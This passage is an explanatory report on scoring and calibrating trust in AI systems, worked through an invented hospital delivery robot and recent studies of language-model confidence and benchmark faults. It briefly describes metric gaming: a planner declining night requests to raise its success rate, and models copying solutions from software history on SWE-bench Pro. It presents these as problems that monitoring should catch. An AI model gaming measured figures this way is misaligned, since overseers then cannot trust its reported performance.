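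With illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence, and some doubt about the side-claims as well, the product came to 0.2. The summed doubts came to more than 1, so the floor was zero. Barrett and colleagues then turned the calculation round and asked how good the seven parts have to be for 95% confidence in the conclusion. If all seven are equally good, the answers are

sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.99286

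product: p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.99270

The total doubt allowed is 5%, so each of the seven parts can have about 0.7% and needs a confidence of about 99.3%. If one part had only 95%, it would account for all 5%, and the other six would have to be certain. Seven parts with 95% each guarantee only 65% for the conclusion, or 70% if they are independent. The complete argument is much longer than this fragment, and if it had a hundred parts, each would need about 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such figures for claims about future attacks and how an organisation would react to them.

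That doubt is reasonable, but the seven parts need 99.3% each only if 95% in the conclusion must be guaranteed without knowing how their doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower bound without it. They also point out that detection, revision and shutdown may share a budget, a team and the same research. If the team's competence makes the three steps likely to succeed or fail together, the chance that all three hold is higher than the product of their separate chances. In the extreme case where all seven doubts are really the same doubt, 95% in each part is enough for 95% in the conclusion.

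Multiplying the probabilities means that every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the score, so a thorough argument that spells out its assumptions scores worse than a careless one that leaves them unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, suggest raising the score by hand to reward an argument made of many small, well-justified steps. This corrects the ranking, but the size of the increase is a matter of opinion, and assessors may differ. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such probabilities mainly for less critical systems. Their method also has assessors check the logic before they calculate anything. While an objection to a claim remains unanswered, every claim that rests on it counts as unsupported, however high the probabilities are.

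The arithmetic is kinder to an argument in which several lines of support lead to the same conclusion and any one of them would be enough. The conclusion then fails only if all the supports fail:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Two independent supports that each score 90% give a combined score of 99%. Barrett and colleagues propose looking for places where an argument could use such supports, provided the supports depend on sufficiently different mechanisms.

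It is dangerous to assume that backups fail independently. Suppose the robot's camera-based detector misses 1% of obstacles, and the hospital adds a laser scanner that also misses 1%. The robot stops if either device detects something. If their misses are unrelated, both miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose that a tenth of each device's misses come from glass doors, which neither can detect. Both then miss an obstacle about once in 900 encounters, which is about eleven times the failure rate calculated by assuming independence. When failures tend to coincide, this assumption leads to an overestimate of the failure rate for a chain of necessary parts, but an underestimate for a set of backups. The hospital should therefore ask for evidence of independence mainly where it relies on a backup, including a list of conditions that could make both devices fail at once.

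### An average of claims: the Trustable Score

The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software, has a framework for arguing that a particular software release is trustworthy. Eclipse aims to calculate, "or at least estimate", a confidence score for each of the framework's main claims. *Trustable Software Framework*, a page from Eclipse's vehicle software project S-CORE, presents those claims as a way to measure an open-source project's trust score.

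The method arranges statements in a graph, with the expectations for the software at the top and pieces of evidence at the bottom. Either an automatic test or an expert, trained to give realistic probabilities, scores each piece of evidence from 0 to 1. According to Eclipse's *The Trustable Score*, the score of any other statement is the mean of the scores of the statements that directly support it, and the calculation works upwards from the evidence. The software implements a more general version:

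s(v) = c(v) × (r(v) + Σ w(v,u) × s(u))

Here s(v) is the score of statement v, and the sum runs over the statements u that support it. The weight w(v,u) is normally one divided by the number of supporting statements. r(v) is a correctness value given directly to v, and c(v) is a completeness factor, which equals 1 if the supporting statements cover everything that v claims. A piece of evidence has no supporting statements, so its score is c × r. Eclipse marks the calculation as work in progress.

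Suppose the hospital enters "the robot is fit for the wards" as the top statement and supports it with the scores of the detector, brakes and planner. With completeness set to 1, the score is their mean, 0.93. If a reviewer notices that the argument omits the operator and sets completeness to 0.9, the score falls to 0.84. If the hospital instead adds a statement about the operator but leaves it unscored, the framework counts it as zero and the score falls to 0.70. Counting missing evidence as zero is sensible because it gives the hospital a reason to collect it. Once someone enters 0.90 for the operator, the score rises to 0.92.

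The completeness factor discourages thin arguments, but the score is still a mean, so it can stay high when an essential statement is false. Suppose five statements support the planner's claim, and one of them is "the planner never sends insulin to the wrong ward". That statement carries a fifth of a third of the total weight, so if it is false, the top score drops by at most 0.07. A statement counts for less the deeper it is in the graph, even if the robot is unusable without it. A reviewer could use Eclipse's sensitivity calculation, which shows how much each statement affects the top score, to find important claims with almost no influence.

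This kind of mean is a reasonable way to track progress, because it rises when developers supply missing evidence and falls when a test starts to fail. But it has the same defect as the robot's 0.93 if it is used as the probability that a release is safe.

### Subjective logic in automated driving

A self-driving car usually contains monitors, small programs that each check whether one component is working. Their results are hard to combine because two monitors may give conflicting results for the same component, a monitor may itself be faulty, and a component that works perfectly is useless if it receives bad data. Declaring the whole car faulty as soon as any monitor reports a fault would discard all the monitors' information about degrees of doubt.

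*Functionality Assessment Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems using Subjective Networks* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2025) uses subjective logic to combine the verdicts. Its graph has a node for each component and each monitor. Some links follow the flow of data, so the program that plans the car's path depends on the map and on the program that works out the car's position. Other links represent how far the system should rely on each monitor.

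The calculation uses three operations. Discounting turns part of a monitor's belief and disbelief into uncertainty if the monitor's own reliability is in doubt. Fusion merges several monitors' opinions about one component, giving more weight to the less uncertain ones. Deduction carries an opinion along the data links. To apply it to the path planner, engineers have to state how likely the planner is to work in each of four cases: map and position both good, only the map good, only the position good, or neither good. Because the graph has the same structure as the software, an engineer can trace a poor overall result back to the component that caused it.

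Orf and colleagues assume that the exchange of data fully describes how the components depend on one another, although their framework allows other kinds of link. In the hospital's robot, a weak battery could slow both the detector and the brakes, even if no data passes between them. Engineers would have to add that link themselves and supply numbers for its effect.

5GAA applies the same logic to a decision a car must make in a fraction of a second. A car ahead brakes hard and reports it by radio. The car behind can check the message's digital signature, but a correctly signed message may still contain a wrong position. The car behind therefore calculates an actual trustworthiness level for the data and compares it with a required level that the manufacturer set in advance. If the data falls short, the car can ignore the message or only show the driver a notice.

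In the worked example, the receiving car has three pieces of direct evidence about the other car's position data. Two are positive and one is negative, which gives a belief of 0.4, a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.4. The other car also vouches for its own sensor with a belief of 1. The receiving car discounts this testimony, because its trust in the other car rests on a single passed software check. One success gives a belief of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 0.67, so the expected value is about 0.67, and this becomes the discounted belief in the sensor. Fusion of the two opinions yields the actual level, which passes on all three counts:

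| Part | Actual level | Required level | Basis of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.66 | at least 0.52 | Risk level 3 out of 5, with a baseline of 0.2 |
| Disbelief | 0.11 | at most 0.175 | Severity of the possible harm, weighted by type |
| Uncertainty | 0.23 | at most 0.4 | Low tolerance, 2 on a scale of 5 |

Separate limits on expected value and uncertainty are better than a single threshold. A message with almost no evidence behind it might reach an acceptable expected value through the base rate alone, but it would exceed the limit on uncertainty.

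However, the actual level is less solid than it appears. This kind of fusion adds up pieces of evidence, so we can work backwards to find how many each opinion contributes. The direct evidence counts as two successes and one failure, as it should, while the other car's discounted testimony counts as four successes and no failures. A single software check, together with the assumption that the other car is right about its own sensor, therefore has more influence than the three direct checks combined. Those three checks also test different things (transmission errors, network disruption and the isolation of the running program), so it isn't obvious that they should count equally, as repeated trials would. 5GAA calls equal counting the most simplistic approach and suggests that weights could improve it.

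The required level depends on choices as well. The manufacturer divides the range between its baseline and 1 into five steps and goes up two steps for risk level 3:

0.2 + 2 × (1 − 0.2) / 5 = 0.52

With a baseline of 0.5 the requirement would be 0.70, and the same message would fail. For disbelief, the analysts rated the possible harm to safety as severe (1), the economic harm as moderate (0.5) and the harm to the car's operation as major (0.75), with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3:

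1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75) = 0.175

With all the weight on safety, the limit would be zero, and one piece of negative evidence would be enough to reject the message. 5GAA leaves the baseline to manufacturers and describes the formulas as illustrations. It considers the method validated for security in the CONNECT research project, but still experimental for safety.

### What arithmetic the scale allows

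Success rates have equal steps and a true zero, so one can average them, multiply them, or say that one failure rate is twice another. Not every number that might go into a trust score has these properties.

An expert who grades components as poor, fair or good is using an ordinal scale, which ranks them without assuming that the steps between grades are equal. The hospital may report the lowest or the median grade, but a mean depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. Suppose one robot has two components graded fair, and another has one graded poor and one graded good. If poor, fair and good are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the two robots have the same mean. The second robot has the higher mean if the codes are 1, 2 and 5, and the first does if they are 1, 2 and 2.5, although all three codings preserve the order of the grades. On an interval scale the steps are equal, so means and differences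 make sense. Products and statements such as "twice as much" need a ratio scale, which also has a true zero.

Wei, Bolton and Humphrey found that people's ratings of their trust in automation are ordinal, can usually be treated as interval, and are unlikely to be ratio. Averaging the nurses' ratings of the robot is therefore usually acceptable, but multiplying ratings is not. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of 7 and 1 have a product of 7, which is higher than the product of 6 for ratings of 3 and 2. If the questionnaire had numbered the same answers from 0 to 6, the products would be 0 and 2, and the order would be reversed. For the same reason, a hospital shouldn't divide a rating of 6 by 7, call the result 0.86 and multiply it by the detector's 0.99. Doing so would also mix a measure of the nurses' trust with a measure of the machine.

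The levels in the 5GAA example raise this problem too. Risk level 3 is worse than level 2, but the rating doesn't show that the gap between them equals the gap between levels 1 and 2. The formula still treats each level as an equal step in required belief. A manufacturer may choose equal steps as a matter of policy, but then the 0.52 results from that choice and isn't a measurement.

People who assess the security of computer systems have generally weighted a system's features and combined them into a score, which they presume to correlate with how far the system deserves trust. DiLuoffo and Michalson make the broader objection that detailed assessments of this kind look quantitative but can still be "fundamentally qualitative" if someone picked the features or weights ad hoc.

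They also describe how the choice of what to assess can mislead. The INTEGRITY separation kernel, a small program at the core of an operating system, received a grade of 6+ on a security scale that goes up to 7. The evaluation left out the device drivers and application software that a complete system needs, as well as hardware through which information might leak from the kernel. The grade may be correct for the kernel, but it can't be used as the grade for a robot that contains the kernel.

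The hospital can test how much its weights matter. Suppose it requires a weighted mean of at least 0.90, gives the planner some share of the weight and divides the rest equally between the detector and the brakes. With 20% of the weight on the planner, the robot scores 0.96 and passes. With 60%, it scores 0.88 and fails. The result changes when the planner's share reaches about 49%. Test results can't settle whether the share should be above or below that level, and neither can calculating the score to more decimal places, because the answer depends on how much a wrong delivery matters compared with a collision.

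## Checking whether the score is accurate

Test results can show whether a score for the planner is accurate, but not how much weight the planner deserves. The hospital compares the scores with outcomes, both overall and for each important group of requests, and checks that the score measures the property it is named after. It has to repeat these checks while the robot is in service, because an accurate score can become inaccurate.

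### Comparing scores with outcomes

Suppose the supplier installs a later version of the planner, which gives a confidence score with every plan, and experienced staff judge its plans for the first 1,000 logged requests. The score is 0.90 every time, and 900 of the plans are right. (These figures are invented too.)

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out true. An analyst can check it with a calibration table, which sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the table, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions. This planner's table has a single row, with average confidence and accuracy both at 0.90, so its ECE is zero.

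The Brier score compares confidence with the outcome for each prediction separately:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − z)²

N is the number of predictions, c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Each right plan adds (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum and each wrong plan adds (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81, which gives

(900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.81) / 1,000 = 0.09

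Whether 0.09 is good depends on how hard the task is. A clerk who knew only that the planner is right 90% of the time, and wrote 0.90 next to every plan, would also score 0.09. The planner's stated confidence therefore contains no information about individual requests. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the hospital told the robot to call for help whenever its confidence fell below 0.80, the robot would never call.

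The Brier score has two advantages over the ECE. It doesn't depend on how the analyst chooses the bins, and a system gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. But the score also improves when a system is right more often, so the hospital needs the calibration table as well. For example, a planner that is right 70% of the time and always states 0.70 scores 0.21, while one that is right 95% of the time and always states 0.95 scores 0.05, although both are perfectly calibrated.

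### Checking each subgroup

The planner's single row looks different once the hospital separates day requests from night requests:

| Requests | Number | Right | Stated confidence | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 846 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.058 |
| Night | 100 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.378 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

During the day, the planner gets 36 more requests right than its confidence implies, and at night it gets 36 fewer, so the errors cancel in the total. Its night score of 0.378 is worse than the 0.25 it would get with a confidence of 0.50 on every request.

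If the planner's confidence were 0.94 by day and 0.54 at night, its ECE would still be zero, but its Brier score would fall from 0.090 to 0.076. The rule about calling for help would then work. The robot would refer the 100 night requests to a person, and those requests account for 46 of the 100 wrong plans.

Chance can't explain the night result, because 54 out of 100 is compatible with true success rates from about 44% to 63%. Results from smaller groups need more caution. If the hospital checks 20 groups with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it should expect one false alarm even if the planner is perfectly calibrated. It makes sense to choose the groups beforehand, based on what might matter, such as shift, ward or type of medicine, and to confirm any surprising result on new requests.

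Judging requests takes staff time, so the hospital may prefer to judge a sample. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 night requests. The hospital would learn more about the night shift by judging 100 day requests and 100 night requests. It would then need to weight the two groups by their real proportions when calculating the overall figures.

### How accurately language models state their confidence

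A planner built on a language model can produce its confidence figure as text, like the rest of its answer. Researchers have tested how well such figures match accuracy, and the results vary widely by model and task.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models six sets of questions, including science trivia, logic problems from law-school admission tests and passages with comprehension questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. To isolate this effect, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the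 truth. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. The models stated 34.2% confidence for the one-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

The hard-easy effect arises when confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. The invented planner is an extreme case, since its confidence doesn't change at all.

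Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better on the age questions. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But the 11 models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question,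 scored 0.105. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, and stating 0.705 every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer must have known fairly well which answers were guesses. The best models matched that, although one volunteer is a thin basis for a comparison with people.

Multiple-choice questions are a long way from the planner's job of carrying out a request in several steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied agents, meaning language models that use tools to complete a task. The agents tried to repair real software in 100 tasks from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, built on the same model, then inspected each repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. The estimates were far too high:

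| Source | Models | Task | Stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, average | Six question sets | 88% | 79% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repair | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Software repair | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repair | 61% | 27% |

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, often because the tests reject correct repairs. Some of the recorded failures may therefore have been successes. If about 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, and a correct repair had been counted as a failure on each of them, the success rates would rise to about 65%, 52% and 57%. All three models would still be overconfident, though Claude only narrowly.

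Kaddour and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen successful repair got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Chance would give 50%, and the reviewing agents scored 58%, 51% and 55%. Asking the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, a simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01. This kind of correction lowers the estimates but keeps them in the same order, so it can't improve the 58%.

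*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. Its conclusion about ranking is more optimistic, because it considers the scores useful for that purpose, though not as probabilities until someone recalibrates them. Without a test, the hospital shouldn't assume that its planner's scores are useful even for ranking.

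Giving the planner more time to think may not make its stated confidence more accurate. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks and overestimated them on average. More reasoning had almost no effect on the error, but more information about the task reduced it. If the planner lacks information at night, such as which wards are closed, supplying it might improve both the plans and the accuracy of the stated confidence.

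### Checking what the score measures

A score can match the recorded outcomes perfectly and still be misleading if those outcomes don't reflect the property the score is named after. The degree to which a measure captures that property is called construct validity. The planner's 900 successes are plans that judges read and accepted. If the hospital reports them as "delivery reliability", it assumes that an acceptable plan gets the right medicine to the right ward on time. It should test this assumption by comparing a sample of plans with the deliveries that followed.

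Many benchmarks for language models have this problem. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found a weakness in almost every one. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". 12% took their test items solely from data that happened to be available, and another 27% did so in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 53% offered any evidence that they measured the right thing. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately.

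Test data chosen for convenience can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams that forbid calculators and therefore use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on such an exam doesn't predict how it will do with large, awkward numbers. Similarly, if the supplier's engineers wrote the planner's test requests in full sentences, a high score would be weak evidence that the planner can handle the abbreviations a tired nurse types at 3 a.m.

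The test items may also be faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults, such as contradictory instructions or wrong reference answers, in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, where a task usually has one numerical answer, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, average results on two agent benchmarks rose by 9.9% and 9.6%.

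The 25.7% is only a rough measurement. When Wang and colleagues compared the agent's reports with three lists of known faults, between 41% and 58% of the reports matched a listed fault exactly. At least one of the lists was incomplete, so some of the other reports may also have been right. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns that a bug in this kind of audit program can produce a false verdict that nobody could detect from the published numbers. But *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that an automated audit found 12 faults in a benchmark that people had already reviewed, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12.

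OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. Engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. They had picked tasks that a model often failed, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty. The best models had already reached 80.9%, close to the highest score one could expect without inside knowledge of the tests.

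The hospital can read its own planner's wrong answers and check whether each one shows a failure to understand the request. It can also check whether the score correlates with other signs of understanding, such as how often nurses correct a delivery, and whether the score changes with things that shouldn't matter, such as the length of a request.

### How an accurate score decays

A score can become less accurate because conditions change, the supplier updates the model, test questions leak into the model's training data, or developers optimise the quantity the hospital measures. Each cause leaves different signs in the data.

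A score can become wrong when conditions change, even if the planner stays the same. If night requests rose from 10% to 30% of the total, the planner's overall success rate would fall from 0.90 to 0.82, but its reported score would still be 0.90. The day and night success rates would not change, so the hospital could tell that only the mix of requests had shifted. If the success rate within either group falls, something else about the requests or the wards has changed, such as the drug list.

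*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine clinical use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody altered the models during the study, but none maintained its pre-deployment performance. Calibration often deteriorated before the systems became noticeably worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients. This is useful for monitoring because a hospital can detect missing inputs at once, while outcomes may take months to be recorded. The study was observational and covered only four systems, so it can't establish that the missing data caused the decline.

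The speed of decay varies widely. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports that the Brier score of a model for predicting highly drug-resistant infections rose from 0.088 in the original validation to 0.326 on patients from 2024, and its ECE from 0.058 to 0.353. Recalibration reduced the ECE to about zero but the Brier score only to 0.207. The model was trained on just 210 cases, so it may have been fragile from the start. By contrast, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found a Brier score of 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none.

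An updated model typically shows up as a sudden change on all wards on the same date. The change may be for better or worse. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a worse Brier score than the older Gemini 2.5 models. To distinguish an update from changed conditions, the hospital can keep a fixed set of old requests and rerun it every month. If the results on the old requests change, the planner has changed. If only the results on live requests get worse, the cause is probably on the wards. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so one run isn't enough. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* recommends about five runs for comparing agents on long tasks.

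When test questions leak into the training data, results improve on the leaked questions but not on new ones of the same kind. OpenAI found more direct evidence of leaks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had considered almost impossible to solve from the descriptions, and every leading model they tested could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, found broken tasks and withdrew the recommendation. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a pass rate of 80.3% must include some of them, and passing a broken task means little. A hospital can protect itself by keeping some test requests secret from the supplier and writing new ones regularly.

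Developers who optimise a measured quantity can improve it without improving the property it is meant to measure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at 2025 workshops held by the US standards institute NIST named this problem, known as Goodhart's law, as a major challenge. If the hospital pays the supplier for a low ECE, the supplier can earn the money with a planner that always states its average success rate. If the hospital pays for the success rate on completed requests, the planner can raise that rate from 0.90 to 0.94 by declining night requests, without improving any plan. One sign of this in the data is that the rewarded figure improves while related figures, such as nurses' corrections or the number of declined requests, stay the same or get worse. Activity logs may also reveal a shortcut. According to The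 Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the software's recorded history.

The hospital should decide in advance what result will trigger a review. A planner with a true accuracy of 90% will usually get between 86% and 94% right in a sample of 200 requests, so if every two-point drop triggered a review, most reviews would be caused by chance. Rao and colleagues list the lack of such thresholds among the problems with current practice, along with ground truth that is often late, expensive or unavailable.

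### Updating confidence during operation

A safety problem could go unnoticed between periodic checks. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose updating the confidence in an assurance case continuously. Each claim in the argument has a subjective logic opinion, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Engineers link a claim to a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold that the system shouldn't cross.

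Their example is a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%, which gives a belief of 0.956 and very little uncertainty. The researchers then added some uncertainty, because the test data might have been poor. In operation, a monitor checks every video frame and records a violation if the program misses at least half of the nearby cones. The counts from ten frames form an opinion about the indicator. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method then updates the claim:

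ω′ = ¬ωₛ ⊠ (ω ⊕ ωₛ)

Here ω is the current opinion of the claim and ωₛ is the opinion of the indicator. The operation ⊕ adds the new evidence to the old. The negation ¬ turns disbelief in the indicator into belief that something is wrong, and ⊠ uses that belief to convert part of the belief in the claim into disbelief. Confidence therefore rises slowly over frames without violations and drops at once when a violation occurs.

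The second step makes a large difference when a claim already has a long record. Suppose a claim about the planner rests on 900 successes and 100 failures, and the next ten requests include two violations. Adding the counts lowers belief only from 0.898 to 0.897. If the method also moves a share of belief equal to the indicator's disbelief, which is 2/12, belief falls to 0.75. Ten requests without violations would then raise it by less than 0.003. A planner with a steady 90% success rate makes two or more mistakes in about a quarter of groups of ten requests, so the hospital couldn't treat every mistake as a violation. It would need an indicator that a sound planner rarely triggers, such as sending a controlled drug to a public area.

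Herd and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator. In a scenario with hidden cones, belief fell after the violations and recovered slowly. The final opinion had less belief than the original one, but also less uncertainty. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night drive provided too little evidence to remove the uncertainty.

The trial showed that the rule reacts as its designers intended, but it didn't test whether the confidence it produces is accurate. In the simulator, the positions of all the cones are known, whereas a hospital often learns only later whether a plan was right. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although neighbouring frames may show the same cones. And because the penalty is designed to depart from ordinary probability calculations, a belief of 0.75 doesn't mean that the claim holds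 in 75% of similar cases. The hospital could use the method as an alarm, but it would still need judged samples of day and night requests to know how often the planner is right.

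## Testing whether users understand the score and act on it well

A score is interpretable if the people who see it can explain what it refers to, and if it makes their reliance on the system more appropriate. Higher trust is not the aim, because a display that raises nurses' trust until they accept every plan also leads them to accept the wrong ones.

### From a score to an action

Suppose a nurse can check the robot's plan before it sets off. The check takes 1 minute, and a wrong delivery costs the ward 20 minutes (both figures are invented). If p is the probability that the plan is right, an unchecked plan costs 20(1 − p) minutes on average, so checking pays when

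20(1 − p) > 1, that is, when p < 0.95

Checking saves time on average when p, the probability that the system is right, is below a threshold. If a check finds every error, the threshold is 1 − (time a check takes ÷ time an error loses). For a one-minute check on a drug whose misdelivery loses 200 minutes, it is 0.995. The threshold is lower if checks miss some errors. For an error that loses 20 minutes, it falls from 0.95 to about 0.94 if checks find only four errors in five.

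The later version of the planner states 0.90 for every plan, so nurses should check every plan. A better score wouldn't change that. The planner's true success rates are 0.94 by day and 0.54 at night, and both are below 0.95. But if a wrong delivery cost only 10 minutes, the threshold would be 0.90, and nurses should check only the night plans. For the 900 day requests and 100 night requests, the total cost would be:

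| Plans that nurses check | Minutes lost if an error costs 20 | Minutes lost if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Night plans only | 1,180 | 640 |

Separate scores for day and night would therefore save 360 minutes in one case and nothing in the other. Before designing a display, the hospital should find out whether the planner's scores fall on both sides of the threshold. If they don't, a fixed rule such as "check every plan" works just as well and doesn't require anyone to interpret a number.

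### Following the number without deciding better

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration…* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reported that people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it displayed high rather than low confidence, but their decisions did not improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) explains that people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. A warning helps little if the user can't do better than the system. The nurse is in a stronger position if checking means looking up the right ward instead of guessing again.

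*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act differently when predicted probabilities are better calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and earned or lost up to 10 cents per loan. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It made no significant difference to people's trust ratings, and their actions followed the predictions about as closely as without it.

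This result is less discouraging than it looks, because the experiment couldn't show whether calibration helps people act at the right threshold. The researchers measured how well people's actions correlated with the predictions, and their calibration method keeps predictions in the same order. The actions of someone who cancels at 70% but should cancel at 40% can still correlate highly with the predictions.

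Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the numbers for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. The theory describes this with a weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here w(p) is the weight that people give to a stated probability p, and γ determines how strongly they distort it. With γ = 0.71, a value from a survey of Americans, w(0.97) is about 0.90, so a system would have to display about 97% to make people act as if the probability were 90%. In both experiments, people's actions followed the predictions significantly more closely when the researchers combined an adjustment of this kind with calibration than when they used calibration alone. Trust ratings again stayed the same.

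The hospital shouldn't copy this method. Nurses told to check every plan below 95% would skip a plan displayed at 97%, although its true probability is 90% and checking it would be worthwhile. The experiments also measured agreement with the predictions, not the quality of decisions. Nizri and colleagues do cite some evidence that exaggeration can improve decisions, from work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which people became more accurate when an AI overstated its confidence. But exaggeration can only help people who would otherwise underuse good advice, and it would mislead anyone who takes the number literally.

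### What people think a percentage means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, most of whom preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. But the users disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had double-checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. This matters on a ward because a nurse who reads "90%" as "already checked" has no reason to check the plan.

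The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who use AI. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants also saw a label (high or low confidence), others a percentage (85% or 30%), and others source icons, with or without a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. A control group saw only the answer.

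Trust ratings were highest for labels and lowest for percentages, but the difference was tiny, at 0.13 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where researchers usually call 0.2 small. Participants rated answers shown with high confidence as only slightly more accurate than those shown with low confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale). Once they learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer affected their trust, but whether it was right had a very large effect (d = 1.9).

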